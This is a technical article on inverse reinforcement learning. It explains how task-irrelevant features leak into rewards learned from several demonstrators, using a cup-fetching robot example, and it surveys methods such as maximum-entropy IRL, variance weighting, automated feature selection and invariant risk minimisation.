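# Learning reward functions from several demonstrations while ignoring features irrelevant to the goal

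## How irrelevant features enter a reward learned from demonstrations

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a learning agent searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), somebody performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Ng and Russell posed this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

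Suppose a household robot must learn to fetch a cup from a table. A person, called the demonstrator, steers its arm through the task a few times. The sequence of states and actions in each attempt is a trajectory. A feature is a measurable property of a state or a trajectory, such as the distance between the gripper and the cup. The robot ultimately needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

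The robot could learn a policy by copying, with a network trained to output whatever action the demonstrator took in each state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe copying as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as learning "why". Learning the "why" helps the robot transfer the task to new situations. If somebody moves the table, the copied arm movements may be useless, but a reward for holding the cup would still describe the task, and the robot could use it to plan or practise new movements. Rewards are also hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving and admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

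But a demonstration records everything that happened, and most of it has nothing to do with the cup. The record includes the route the demonstrator took, the sleeve they wore and the lamp they worked under. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, lists "What should we learn to imitate?" among the field's basic design questions, because expert demonstrations often contain much information irrelevant to the task.

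A feature is goal-relevant if the true reward depends on it. A distractor is a feature that the learner can see and may reward even though the true reward does not depend on it. Distractors enter the learned reward through spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the demonstrated behaviour that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the task. For example, the left side of the table is a distractor if the task is just to fetch the cup, but it is goal-relevant if the owner also wants to avoid disturbing a cat asleep on the right side.

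### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w the list of weights. The total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], and the value of π is w·μ(π).

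So the learner can do well without knowing w. If its policy has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm finds such a policy by alternating two steps. It picks the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms every policy found so far, then solves for the best policy under those weights. It stops when the demonstrator's advantage is at most ε.

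The guarantee covers the policy but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the true reward, and their driving experiment gives a small example. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, the last of which was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The resulting policy matched the demonstration closely. It spent all of its time in the middle lane and had a collision rate of 0.054, against 0.060 in the demonstration. Its weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the described style favours left over right. Collisions got a small positive weight of 0.009, although they were supposed to be irrelevant to the driver.

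Irrelevant features also increase the number of demonstrations needed. In another experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid into 64 regions, gave each region its own feature, and set roughly nine in ten of the true weights to zero. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which features had non-zero weight. Their theoretical bound shows a similar pattern, with the sufficient number of demonstrations growing slightly faster than the number of features.

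### The maximum-entropy model

Many different distributions over trajectories can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, write the derivation out in full, and it is short. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. Maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the model's average Σ P(τ) f(τ) equals f̃. Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and a list of multipliers w to the second, differentiate with respect to P(τ), and set the result to zero:

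−log P(τ) − 1 + λ + w·f(τ) = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all the trajectories under consideration. The reward of a trajectory is w·f(τ), so its probability rises exponentially with its reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

In practice the algorithm finds w by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

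f̃ − E_w[f(τ)],

the demonstrators' feature averages minus the model's. Training raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators show more often than the model does, lowers the weight of any feature they show less often, and comes to rest when the two sets of averages agree. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that connects IRL with its counterpart in econometrics, stress that maximising entropy under the matching constraint and maximising likelihood are the same problem. (The trajectory version above suits tasks where actions have certain effects. Where they do not, it is biased towards risk, and Ziebart and colleagues later replaced it with a version that counts only the randomness of the policy.)

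The fit sets a feature's weight using only the gradient, which is the difference between the feature's average in the demonstrations and its average under the model. The gradient does not depend on why the demonstrators' average is high. A feature gets zero weight only if the model would match that average without it.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a demonstrator's exact weights "ill-posed". For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Maximum entropy rules out that case, because under zero reward all trajectories would be equally likely, but subtler cases remain.

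Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of them. Take any reward r and any function h of the state, and form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s),

where β is the discount factor and p(s′|s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Both rewards produce the same policy. For the kitchen robot, let h equal 1 on the left side of the table and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward pays the robot for entering the left side, then takes the payment back in instalments while the robot stays and when it leaves, and the discounted sum is zero. So a reward function can mention the left side prominently and have no effect on behaviour in this kitchen. If the layout changes and actions lead to different places, the payments no longer cancel, and the two rewards recommend different things.

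The same survey also includes a trivial reward, r(s, a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates the demonstrator's habits as preferences.

Early work limited these problems by restricting which features the reward could use. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) recounts that the first methods used a weighted sum of features that researchers had selected by hand. Ziebart and colleagues described each road segment with 22 counts covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. The colour of the car in front could not enter their reward because it was not one of those features. Later methods gave up this protection for flexibility. Rawat and Rust describe Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method in which a neural network learns the features and the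 reward together, and a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters.

A network that receives raw states or pixels can base its reward on anything visible. Suppose a red mat lies under the cup, and in every trajectory used to fit the reward, the gripper touches either both or neither. Then only the sum of the cup and mat weights affects the likelihood, so putting all the reward on the cup, all of it on the mat, or any split between them fits equally well. An engineer can look for such coincidences by eye among 22 features, but this is harder with the thousands in an image.

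### The left side of the table

In the cup example, let feature g be 1 if the robot reaches the cup and 0 otherwise, and let feature d count visits to the left side of the table. Each trajectory used for fitting has d equal to 0 or 1, and the trajectories are split equally among the four combinations of g and d. The true reward depends only on g.

Demonstrator A supplies 90 demonstrations, reaches the cup in 95% of them and goes round the left side in 90%. Demonstrator B supplies 10, also reaches the cup in 95%, and goes left in 10%. Perhaps A is left-handed or stands nearer that side. For each demonstrator, the route has no bearing on success, so g and d are independent.

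Now put all 100 demonstrations in one dataset. The average of g is 0.95. The average of d is (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/100 = 0.82. Because the four combinations are equally available, Z factors into (1 + exp(w_g))(1 + exp(w_d)), and the model's average for each feature depends only on that feature's own weight:

E[g] = exp(w_g)/(1 + exp(w_g)), and likewise for d.

Setting these equal to the demonstrators' averages gives

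w_g = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94,
w_d = ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.

The fitted reward therefore values going left at about half of what it values reaching the cup.

| Trajectory | Reward in the pooled fit | Probability under the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cup, goes left | 4.46 | 77.9% |
| Reaches the cup, avoids the left | 2.94 | 17.1% |
| Misses the cup, goes left | 1.52 | 4.1% |
| Misses the cup, avoids the left | 0 | 0.9% |

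This reward fits the dataset perfectly, with probabilities exactly equal to the pooled frequencies. But it misrepresents the goal in two of its four rows, where the robot receives 1.52 for its choice of route. Applying the log-frequency reward to the pooled route choice gives ln 0.82 for going left and ln 0.18 for not going left, and the difference is also 1.52. The weight on d therefore represents the demonstrators' habit of going left as a preference for that route.

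More demonstrations in the same proportions would not help. With 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B, the average of d stays at 0.82 and the estimate of its weight only becomes more certain. Changing the proportions would change the weight. If A and B had supplied 50 each, the average of d would have been 0.5 and its weight zero. If B had supplied 90 and A 10, the weight would have been −1.52, and the learned reward would have penalised the left side. The task and the two people are the same in all three cases, so w_d here measures which person supplied more demonstrations.

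The weight w_d also depends on which trajectories were available, an effect hidden by the assumption that all combinations are equally available. Maximum-entropy weights express how far the demonstrators depart from a uniform choice among the available trajectories. If 82% of those trajectories passed on the left, w_d would be zero at the same pooled average. If only 10% did, w_d would be 3.71, more than the weight on reaching the cup. The engineer often chooses the set of trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, fitted their driving model over a restricted class of reasonably good paths, partly to make computation faster.

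An ℓ1 penalty, which subtracts c times the sum of the absolute weights from the average log-likelihood, can remove the route feature here, but only because the demonstrators happened to be more consistent about reaching the cup than about the route. Ziebart and colleagues point out that such a penalty arises naturally when the feature averages are uncertain, with a strength that depends on the uncertainty. In a sample of this size the average of d is uncertain by three or four percentage points, and c = 0.04 lowers w_d only from 1.52 to 1.27. To reduce w_d to zero, c must reach 0.32, the gap between the observed average of 0.82 and the 0.5 that an indifferent model would give. The gap for reaching the cup is 0.45, so c = 0.35 would remove the route and keep the goal, with w_g cut to 0.41. If the pooled rate of going left had been 97%, increasing c would have removed the goal first.

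### What pooling hides

The pooled dataset doesn't record who gave each demonstration. Ninety attempts that mostly go left and ten that mostly do not become a hundred attempts that go left 82% of the time. One person with a mild preference could produce the same figure, as could a hundred people of whom 82 always go left. A fit that uses only the averages returns the same weight in all three cases. Because it cannot compare demonstrators, it cannot use the example's clearest hint that the route is irrelevant, which is that A and B succeed equally often by different routes.

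Pooling suited the early work, which often aimed at prediction. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, cut them into about 13,000 trips, and fitted a single set of weights that they called the drivers' "collective utility function". On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. This improvement is weak evidence that the features in the learned reward were relevant to the drivers' goals. The held-out trips came from the same pool of drivers, so an irrelevant feature could still improve the score if it reflected a habit common enough to shape the training data.

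Nor does pooling necessarily show up as a bad fit. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world with two simulated experts, one of whom prefers to cross grass and the other rocks, then shuffled their trajectories together without labels. They fitted the mixture twice with the same method, once with a single reward for everybody and once with two. Over 50 repetitions the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.73 with one reward and −203.70 with two. The authors report the difference as statistically significant, and it went in the expected direction, but it amounts to 0.03 on a scale of two hundred. Anyone who had run only the single-reward version would have had no reason to suspect that the data came from two experts with opposed tastes. (The tastes in that experiment were part of what each expert was really after, so they are not distractors in the strict sense. The arithmetic of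 averaging is the same.)

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also makes the irrelevant weight harder to detect. A robot that matches the pooled averages will reach the cup 95% of the time and go left 82% of the time, and under the true reward it does exactly as well as the people it learned from. As long as it imitates them in the same kitchen, the weight of 1.52 does not hurt its performance, and no test of task success will find it. The weight starts to matter when a policy maximises the learned reward, because d counts visits and the policy may earn more reward by making more than one.

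## Selecting features by how consistently demonstrations treat them

Suppose a person reaches for a cup ten times. The route, speed and starting point differ each time, but the hand always ends at the cup, so reaching the cup is probably part of the goal. In the early 2000s, researchers in robot programming by demonstration, a field in which people teach robots by performing the task, turned this idea into algorithms. They called the problem "what to imitate".

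*Discovering optimal imitation strategies* (Billard, Epars and colleagues, 2004) treats the features that appear most often as the relevant ones. A demonstrator moved coloured boxes on a table, repeating each task five times to make the intended feature stand out. The software counted which box moved, in which direction and with which arm, then scored each possible rule by the proportion of movements that shared the most common value. For example, if the demonstrator used the right arm for four of five movements, the rule "always use the same arm" would score 0.8. The system distinguished all the intended rules in simulation. But the score does not correct for chance. Over five movements, choosing an arm by coin toss would score at least 0.6, whereas choosing at random among eight directions could score as little as 0.2.

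### Weighting features by their variance

Distances and angles are continuous, so counting suits them badly. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, measured consistency by variance instead. A teacher stood behind a small humanoid robot and moved its arms through each task four to seven times. The robot recorded its joint angles, the positions of its hands, and the distances from its hands to the object in each direction. Software then compressed the recordings, aligned them in time and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions. At each time step this gave an average x̂ and a covariance matrix V for each of the three groups of measurements. To repeat the task, the robot computed the movement that minimised

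H = Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)ᵀ Wₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ), with Wₖ = Vₖ⁻¹,

where k runs over the three groups. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the weight is 1/σ². A feature that varies by 1 cm across demonstrations therefore counts a hundred times as much as one that varies by 10 cm.

The weights change as the task goes on. In one task, the teacher grabbed a bucket and brought it to the same place each time. The distances between the hands and the bucket varied little in the middle of the movement, while the hands were grabbing and holding it, and the positions of the hands in the room varied little at the end. So the robot's cost function emphasised the bucket first and the destination later, although nobody had programmed either goal. The robot also coped with small changes in the bucket's starting position.

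H is a cost, so its negative can serve as a reward. The maximum-entropy model leads to the same weights. If x and x² are the features, the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrators' mean and variance is a Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(−(x − x̂)²/2σ²). The reward is the exponent, so it penalizes the squared deviation from x̂ with weight 1/σ², up to a factor of one half. This result holds only if every value of x was equally available to the demonstrator, which is often not the case.

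### Comparing with reference behaviour

The table's height never varies either. Suppose sensor noise alone gives the measured height a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, while the final gap between gripper and cup has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The inverse-variance rule then gives the table's height a weight of 100 and the gap a weight of 1.

A naive teacher can cause the same problem. Calinon and colleagues pointed out that such a teacher may repeat the task the same way every time, whereas an expert explores the variations the task allows. Everything the naive teacher does then has low variance, so the rule treats all of it as part of the task.

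Pais Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues, in *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations*, dealt with the table by requiring a relevant variable to change during a demonstration and to change in the same way each time. Their criterion for a variable x is

C(x) = Var_window(x) − Var_trials(x),

where the first term is the variance over a stretch of time within a demonstration, the second is the variance across demonstrations at the same moment, and both are normalised. The table's height has almost no variance of either kind, so it scores about zero. A force that rises and falls on the same schedule in every demonstration scores high.

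In a test of this method, a robot arm learned to grate vegetables from 18 demonstrations, with three kinds of vegetable and three arrangements of the objects. The criterion selected position as the relevant variable for reaching the grater and vertical force for grating. The resulting controller completed 88% of its passes over the blade, averaged over five rounds. Replaying a recorded movement completed 12% with position control and 52.5% with a fixed stiffness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its controller drew on all 18 demonstrations and could vary its stiffness, while each replay copied a single demonstration.

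Pais Ureche and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion does not directly apply to tasks where the goal is to keep something constant. If the cup is full, the demonstrator will keep it level on the way back. Its tilt then varies neither within nor across demonstrations, so C is about zero, as it is for the table.

To tell the two apart, the learner has to know what the feature would have done if nobody had cared about it. Suppose a feature has standard deviation σ_D in the demonstrations and σ_0 in some reference behaviour, with Gaussian distributions around the same mean. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is a constant minus

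½ (1/σ_D² − 1/σ_0²)(x − x̂)².

For that one feature, this is the reward that would turn the reference behaviour into the demonstrated behaviour. As the feature's variance in the reference, σ_0², grows without limit, 1/σ_0² goes to zero and the weight reduces to the inverse-variance rule. When the feature varies as much in the reference as in the demonstrations, the weight is zero.

The table below gives invented standard deviations for the kitchen robot under two references.

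| Feature | Demonstrations | Random motion | Shortest path to the cup and back | Why it is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap between gripper and cup | 1 cm | 20 cm | 1 cm | Wanted |
| Tilt of the full cup on the way back | 2° | 40° | 25° | Wanted |
| Height of the table | 0.1 cm | 0.1 cm | 0.1 cm | Nothing could change it |
| Sideways detour on the way to the cup | 2 cm | 15 cm | 2 cm | A by-product of heading for the cup |

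Comparing the demonstrations with random motion lowers the weight on the table's height from 100 to zero, but the small detour still looks deliberate because random motion wanders. Shortest paths explain the detour, but they also explain the final gap, because computing a shortest path to the cup assumes that the cup is the goal. Random motion is therefore the better comparison for finding the goal. Once the goal is known, shortest paths are better for finding further wishes.

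By-products also appeared in practice when Pais Ureche and colleagues studied a second task, removing a battery from a charging stand. They found that torque and force mattered about equally on one axis, although the sideways forces were only a reaction to pulling the battery out. They needed an extra analysis of which measurements influenced which others before they could reduce force control to a single axis.

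Maximum-entropy IRL already compares demonstrations with reference behaviour, because its gradient is the demonstrators' feature average minus the model's. When all the weights are zero, the model picks at random from the available trajectories. A feature that behaviour can't change has the same average for both, so its weight stays at zero. As the weight on reaching the cup grows, the model heads for the cup more often, and if reward is given for each moment spent there, its paths also get straighter. There is then little or no difference in detours for a separate weight to correct.

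The zero weight on the table's height is only a default, though. Even if the owner strongly preferred a high table, demonstrations at a table of fixed height would look the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an earlier result that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) can remove this kind of ambiguity. In the kitchen, giving the table a height-adjustment button would change the dynamics enough. The paper's own aim is to choose the dynamics so that the expert has to give as few demonstrations as possible.

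### Selecting from a long list of candidates

An engineer can go through a table like the one above by hand if it has only a handful of measurements. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an early algorithm for longer lists. It starts from a large collection of simple components and builds features as logical conjunctions of those relevant to the demonstrated policy, such as "driving fast and close to a police car". Because the features refer to components, the learned reward can be used in any new environment where those components exist.

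On a simulated highway, this algorithm mispredicted a "lawful" driver 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for a margin-based method without feature selection, 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method, and 42.7% for a random baseline. The methods differed more in speed. The expert averaged 2.41, on a scale where the slowest policies drove at about 1. The algorithm averaged 2.31, while the two methods without feature selection averaged less than 1.1. Levine and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of irrelevant features.

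They also tried a competing method that could add new features but not discard irrelevant ones. It did no better than the plain margin-based method. When they started it from a single speed feature known to be relevant, its average speed matched the lawful driver's exactly, at 2.41, but it sometimes sped in the right lane, which that driver did not do. Their 2011 follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, estimates how relevant each feature is while fitting a nonlinear reward.

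A more recent method, from *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024), starts without any hand-made components. It generates candidate features from the state s, a list of d numbers such as positions and speeds. The candidates are the d numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of d + d(d+1)/2. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables and therefore 14 candidates.

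They chose second-order polynomials because of a link to the moments of the state distribution. IRL makes the policy's feature averages match the demonstrator's. If the features include s and the products in ssᵀ, the policy matches E[s] and E[ssᵀ]. The covariance is

cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ,

so it matches as well. With squares among the features, a reward can therefore express that a quantity should stay steady, which a weighted sum of the raw state variables cannot do.

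The selection step takes the logarithm of the maximum-entropy formula:

log P(τ) = w·f(τ) − log Z(w).

So the log-probability of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant, and a feature that belongs in the reward should help predict that log-probability. The method then works as follows.

1. Estimate how densely the demonstrations visit each region of the state space, by placing a small Gaussian bump on every recorded state and adding the bumps up.
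2. Multiply the estimated densities of the states in each demonstration to get P(τ). This treats the states as independent, which avoids modelling the dynamics.
3. Take each candidate feature in turn and measure how well its total over a trajectory predicts log P(τ). The measure is an F-statistic, which for a correlation r over N trajectories equals (N − 2)r²/(1 − r²).
4. Keep the features with the highest F and fit their weights with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, training a new policy after each update.

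The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward of three standard control tasks, with 200 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 100 for the third. The table shows the average true reward that new policies earned after training on each learned reward.

| Task | Raw state variables | All candidates | Hand-picked | Selected | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
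| Pendulum | −467.8 | −220.8 | −214.1 | −216.8 | −157.0 |
| CartPole | 8.4 | 114.7 | 92.9 | 454.9 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot | −500.0 | −132.3 | −500.0 | −134.6 | −73.5 |

Selection made a large difference to the score only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using all the candidate features worked about as well, although the selected features gave a distribution of states closer to the expert's. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations may explain why the full set did worse in some cases, but they did not add irrelevant features to test this. They report that the method used significantly fewer features but do not say how many in the text.

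The ranking has a weakness that these tasks could not reveal. It favors features that predict which demonstrations are typical, and a feature can do this even if it reflects a habit rather than the goal. In the 100 pooled demonstrations from the cup example, 95% reach the cup and 82% go left. If the density estimate recovers these frequencies, reaching the cup has an F of about 119 and going left has an F of about 81. An F above 4 would normally count as significant, so the route passes easily. If both demonstrators had reached the cup every time, the ranking would keep the route but drop the goal, because a feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

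A follow-up paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, October 2024), partly repairs this. It adds trajectories from a barely trained policy and labels them with log-probabilities drawn from the bottom tenth of the expert's range. The paper presents these trajectories as a guard against overfitting, but they also supply the missing reference behaviour. The barely trained policy often misses the cup, so reaching the cup now separates high labels from low ones even if the experts never fail. The table's height still doesn't predict the label. Going left would probably still be selected, since the experts do it more often than a policy that wanders.

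The follow-up also extends the candidates to the third order and estimates P(τ) from pairs of consecutive states, so it no longer treats the states as independent. The tasks involve simulated walking robots, again with trained policies as demonstrators. The comparison method, adversarial IRL, learns a reward by training a neural network with 609 parameters to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour.

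| Task | Features kept | Selected | Raw state variables | Adversarial IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected features beat both alternatives on every task. On Ant, they scored above the expert, though both scores had standard deviations above 900. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward over 150 trajectories.

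An engineer can read twelve terms and question each one, which is not possible with 609 network weights. The largest weight in the HalfCheetah reward, 1.59, is on forward velocity, which makes sense for a robot whose task is to run forwards. Doubling this coefficient raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. Other terms are harder to interpret, such as 0.57·s₁·s₃, a product of two state variables. The paper does not explain why this product should be rewarded. The term may stand in for part of the true reward, which depends on distance and torque that the learner could not see, or it may describe the expert's particular gait.

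Later work has mostly used penalties to make the weights sparse. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) adds λ|Δw| + (β/2)‖Δw‖² to each weight update, so that the most important features change first rather than all at once. According to *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026), most feature selection in reinforcement learning relies on the ℓ1 penalty, though that literature mainly concerns predicting future rewards when the reward function is already known. In IRL, such penalties have the same limitation as in the cup example: they can remove the goal's feature before that of a strong enough habit.

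### Agreement by chance

The more candidate features there are, the more will look consistent by chance. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers, which yield 1,139 candidates up to the third order, and the experiment used 150 demonstrations. If none of those candidates mattered, about 57 would pass a test at the usual 5% level.

The problem is easiest to calculate for yes/no features, such as whether the demonstrator used the right hand or passed the lamp on the near side. Suppose there are M irrelevant features, each of n demonstrators gives one demonstration, and each feature appears with probability one half, independently from one demonstrator to the next. The demonstrators agree on a given feature if all of them show it or none does, which has probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The expected number of unanimous irrelevant features is therefore

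M × 2^(1−n).

With 100 irrelevant features, 5 demonstrators all agree on about 6.3 of them on average, and 10 demonstrators on about 0.2. If the features are also independent of one another, the chance that all demonstrators agree on at least one irrelevant feature is 99.8% with 5 demonstrators and 18% with 10.

The required number of demonstrators grows slowly with the number of features. Keeping the expected number of false agreements below 0.05 takes 12 demonstrators for 100 features and 19 for 10,000. Having an engineer or a language model shorten the list in advance therefore helps only a little. Cutting 100 candidates to 10 reduces the number of demonstrators needed by three or four.

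The assumption that an irrelevant feature appears in a demonstration with probability one half matters much more. Most people are right-handed, and many other habits are about as common. If an irrelevant feature appears in each demonstration with probability p, the chance that all n demonstrations agree on it is pⁿ + (1−p)ⁿ, which falls slowly as n grows when p = 0.9. Demonstrators also make mistakes, so their demonstrations may not all agree even on the real goal.

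| Demonstrators | Unanimous irrelevant features out of 100, p = 0.5 | The same, p = 0.9 | Chance that all show a goal feature that each shows 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 59 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 35 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 12 | 36% |

With common habits, it takes 44 demonstrators to bring the expected number below one, and by then a rule of strict unanimity would discard the goal about nine times in ten. A looser rule keeps the goal more often but lets more accidents through. If 9 out of 10 is enough, the goal survives with probability 91%, and the expected number of false agreements at p = 0.5 rises from 0.2 to 2.1. Knowing how common each habit is would help more, since nine right-handed demonstrators out of ten is what anyone would expect if the hand did not matter. (None of these figures hold when the demonstrators are not independent, for instance because the same person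 trained them all.)

The n in these formulas counts independent choices, and repeated demonstrations by one person may contain only one. If a left-handed demonstrator fetches the cup ninety times, using the left hand each time reflects a single habit. For habits like that, the 100 demonstrations in the cup example are closer to n = 2 than to n = 100.

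## Penalising features that demonstrators use differently

Even when demonstrators choose their routes independently, differences between their choices are informative. In the cup example, A goes round the left side in 90% of attempts and B in 10%, yet both reach the cup 95% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the left side a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 when fitted to A's demonstrations alone and −2.20 when fitted to B's alone. The weight on reaching the cup is 2.94 in both fits. A learner that keeps the two sets of demonstrations separate can detect that only the left-side weight varies.

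Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, built a training method on this comparison. They treat each demonstrator's data as a separate setting and penalise the reward model when changing it would improve its fit to individual settings. They assume that all the demonstrators perform the task well, so they must share at least part of their reward, and that personal preferences account for the rest. A setting can also be a group of demonstrations from one environment or one set of starting positions.

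They express the idea in causal terms. Each step of a trajectory has a label, expert-level or not, and the probability of the expert label rises exponentially with the reward. The demonstrator's identity may affect which states and actions occur, but once the state and action are known, it should carry no further information about the label. Pooling the demonstrations can break this condition. Because A supplied most of them, being on the left becomes evidence that a step is expert-level.

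### Invariant risk minimisation

The penalty comes from work on classifiers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted an image classifier to recognise a cow on a beach even though most cows in its training images stood in green pastures. They blamed part of the problem on shuffling together data from different sources. For example, the best-known dataset of handwritten digits was collected from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers deliberately mixed the writers' digits. Mixing makes the training and test data alike, but it removes the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

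They illustrate the alternative with a small regression problem. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. The noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in the first setting and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both settings. Adding X₂ improves the fit, but the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are then 0.09 and 0.91 in the first setting and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. This change indicates that the prediction relies on an unstable relationship.

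Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which converts the input into features, and a predictor w, which makes predictions from those features. Training minimises the total error over all settings, on the condition that the same w is the best choice in each setting separately.

That condition is expensive to check, because it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every setting. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1, so that Φ becomes the whole predictor, and asks whether multiplying its output by some other number would reduce the error in any setting. It minimises

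Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rᵉ is the average error in setting e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero in a setting when no small rescaling would help there.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that measuring how far each setting's best weights lie from the shared ones works badly. Suppose the representation has shrunk a distractor to a small fraction c of its original size. A setting that benefits from the distractor can undo the shrinking with a weight proportional to 1/c. The measured distance therefore grows as the representation gets cleaner, then drops suddenly when c reaches zero, whereas the derivative has no such jump.

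### Deriving the penalty for a reward

In maximum-entropy IRL, the error in a setting is minus the log-likelihood of its demonstrations. Write the reward of a trajectory as ψ·φ(τ), where a network computes the features φ and ψ is a list of weights on them. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to ψ is, as before, the demonstrators' feature averages minus the model's. The penalty is the squared length of this gap in setting e:

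Dₑ = ‖Eₑ[φ(τ)] − E_ψ[φ(τ)]‖²,

where Eₑ is the average over the setting's demonstrations and E_ψ the average under the model. Ordinary fitting averages the gap over all demonstrations, so A's gap and B's gap can cancel out. Squaring each setting's gap before adding them up prevents this.

The effect of the penalty depends on whether it can change φ. Suppose φ consisted of two fixed features, g (reaching the cup) and d (going left). A's average for d is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. No model can match both, so no choice of weights brings the penalty to zero. The penalty is smallest when the model's average for d is 0.5. With fixed features, then, the penalty only makes the demonstrators count equally.

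Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore use the penalty to train the network that computes φ. In the simplest case, the network outputs one number, the reward r(τ) itself, and ψ is fixed at 1 as in IRMv1. The penalty becomes

Dₑ = (Eₑ[r(τ)] − E_r[r(τ)])²,

the squared gap between the average reward of demonstrator e and that of the model. It is zero in all settings only if every demonstrator earns the same average reward as the model.

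For the cup, let r = w_g·g + w_d·d, and let m_g and m_d be the model's averages for the two features. The two conditions are

for A: w_g(0.95 − m_g) + w_d(0.9 − m_d) = 0,
for B: w_g(0.95 − m_g) + w_d(0.1 − m_d) = 0.

Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.8·w_d = 0, so the weight on the left side must be zero. The weight on the cup can then be either 0 or 2.94, and the likelihood term picks 2.94. (If A and B went left equally often, the subtraction would say nothing about w_d, and the penalty would leave the habit in the reward.)

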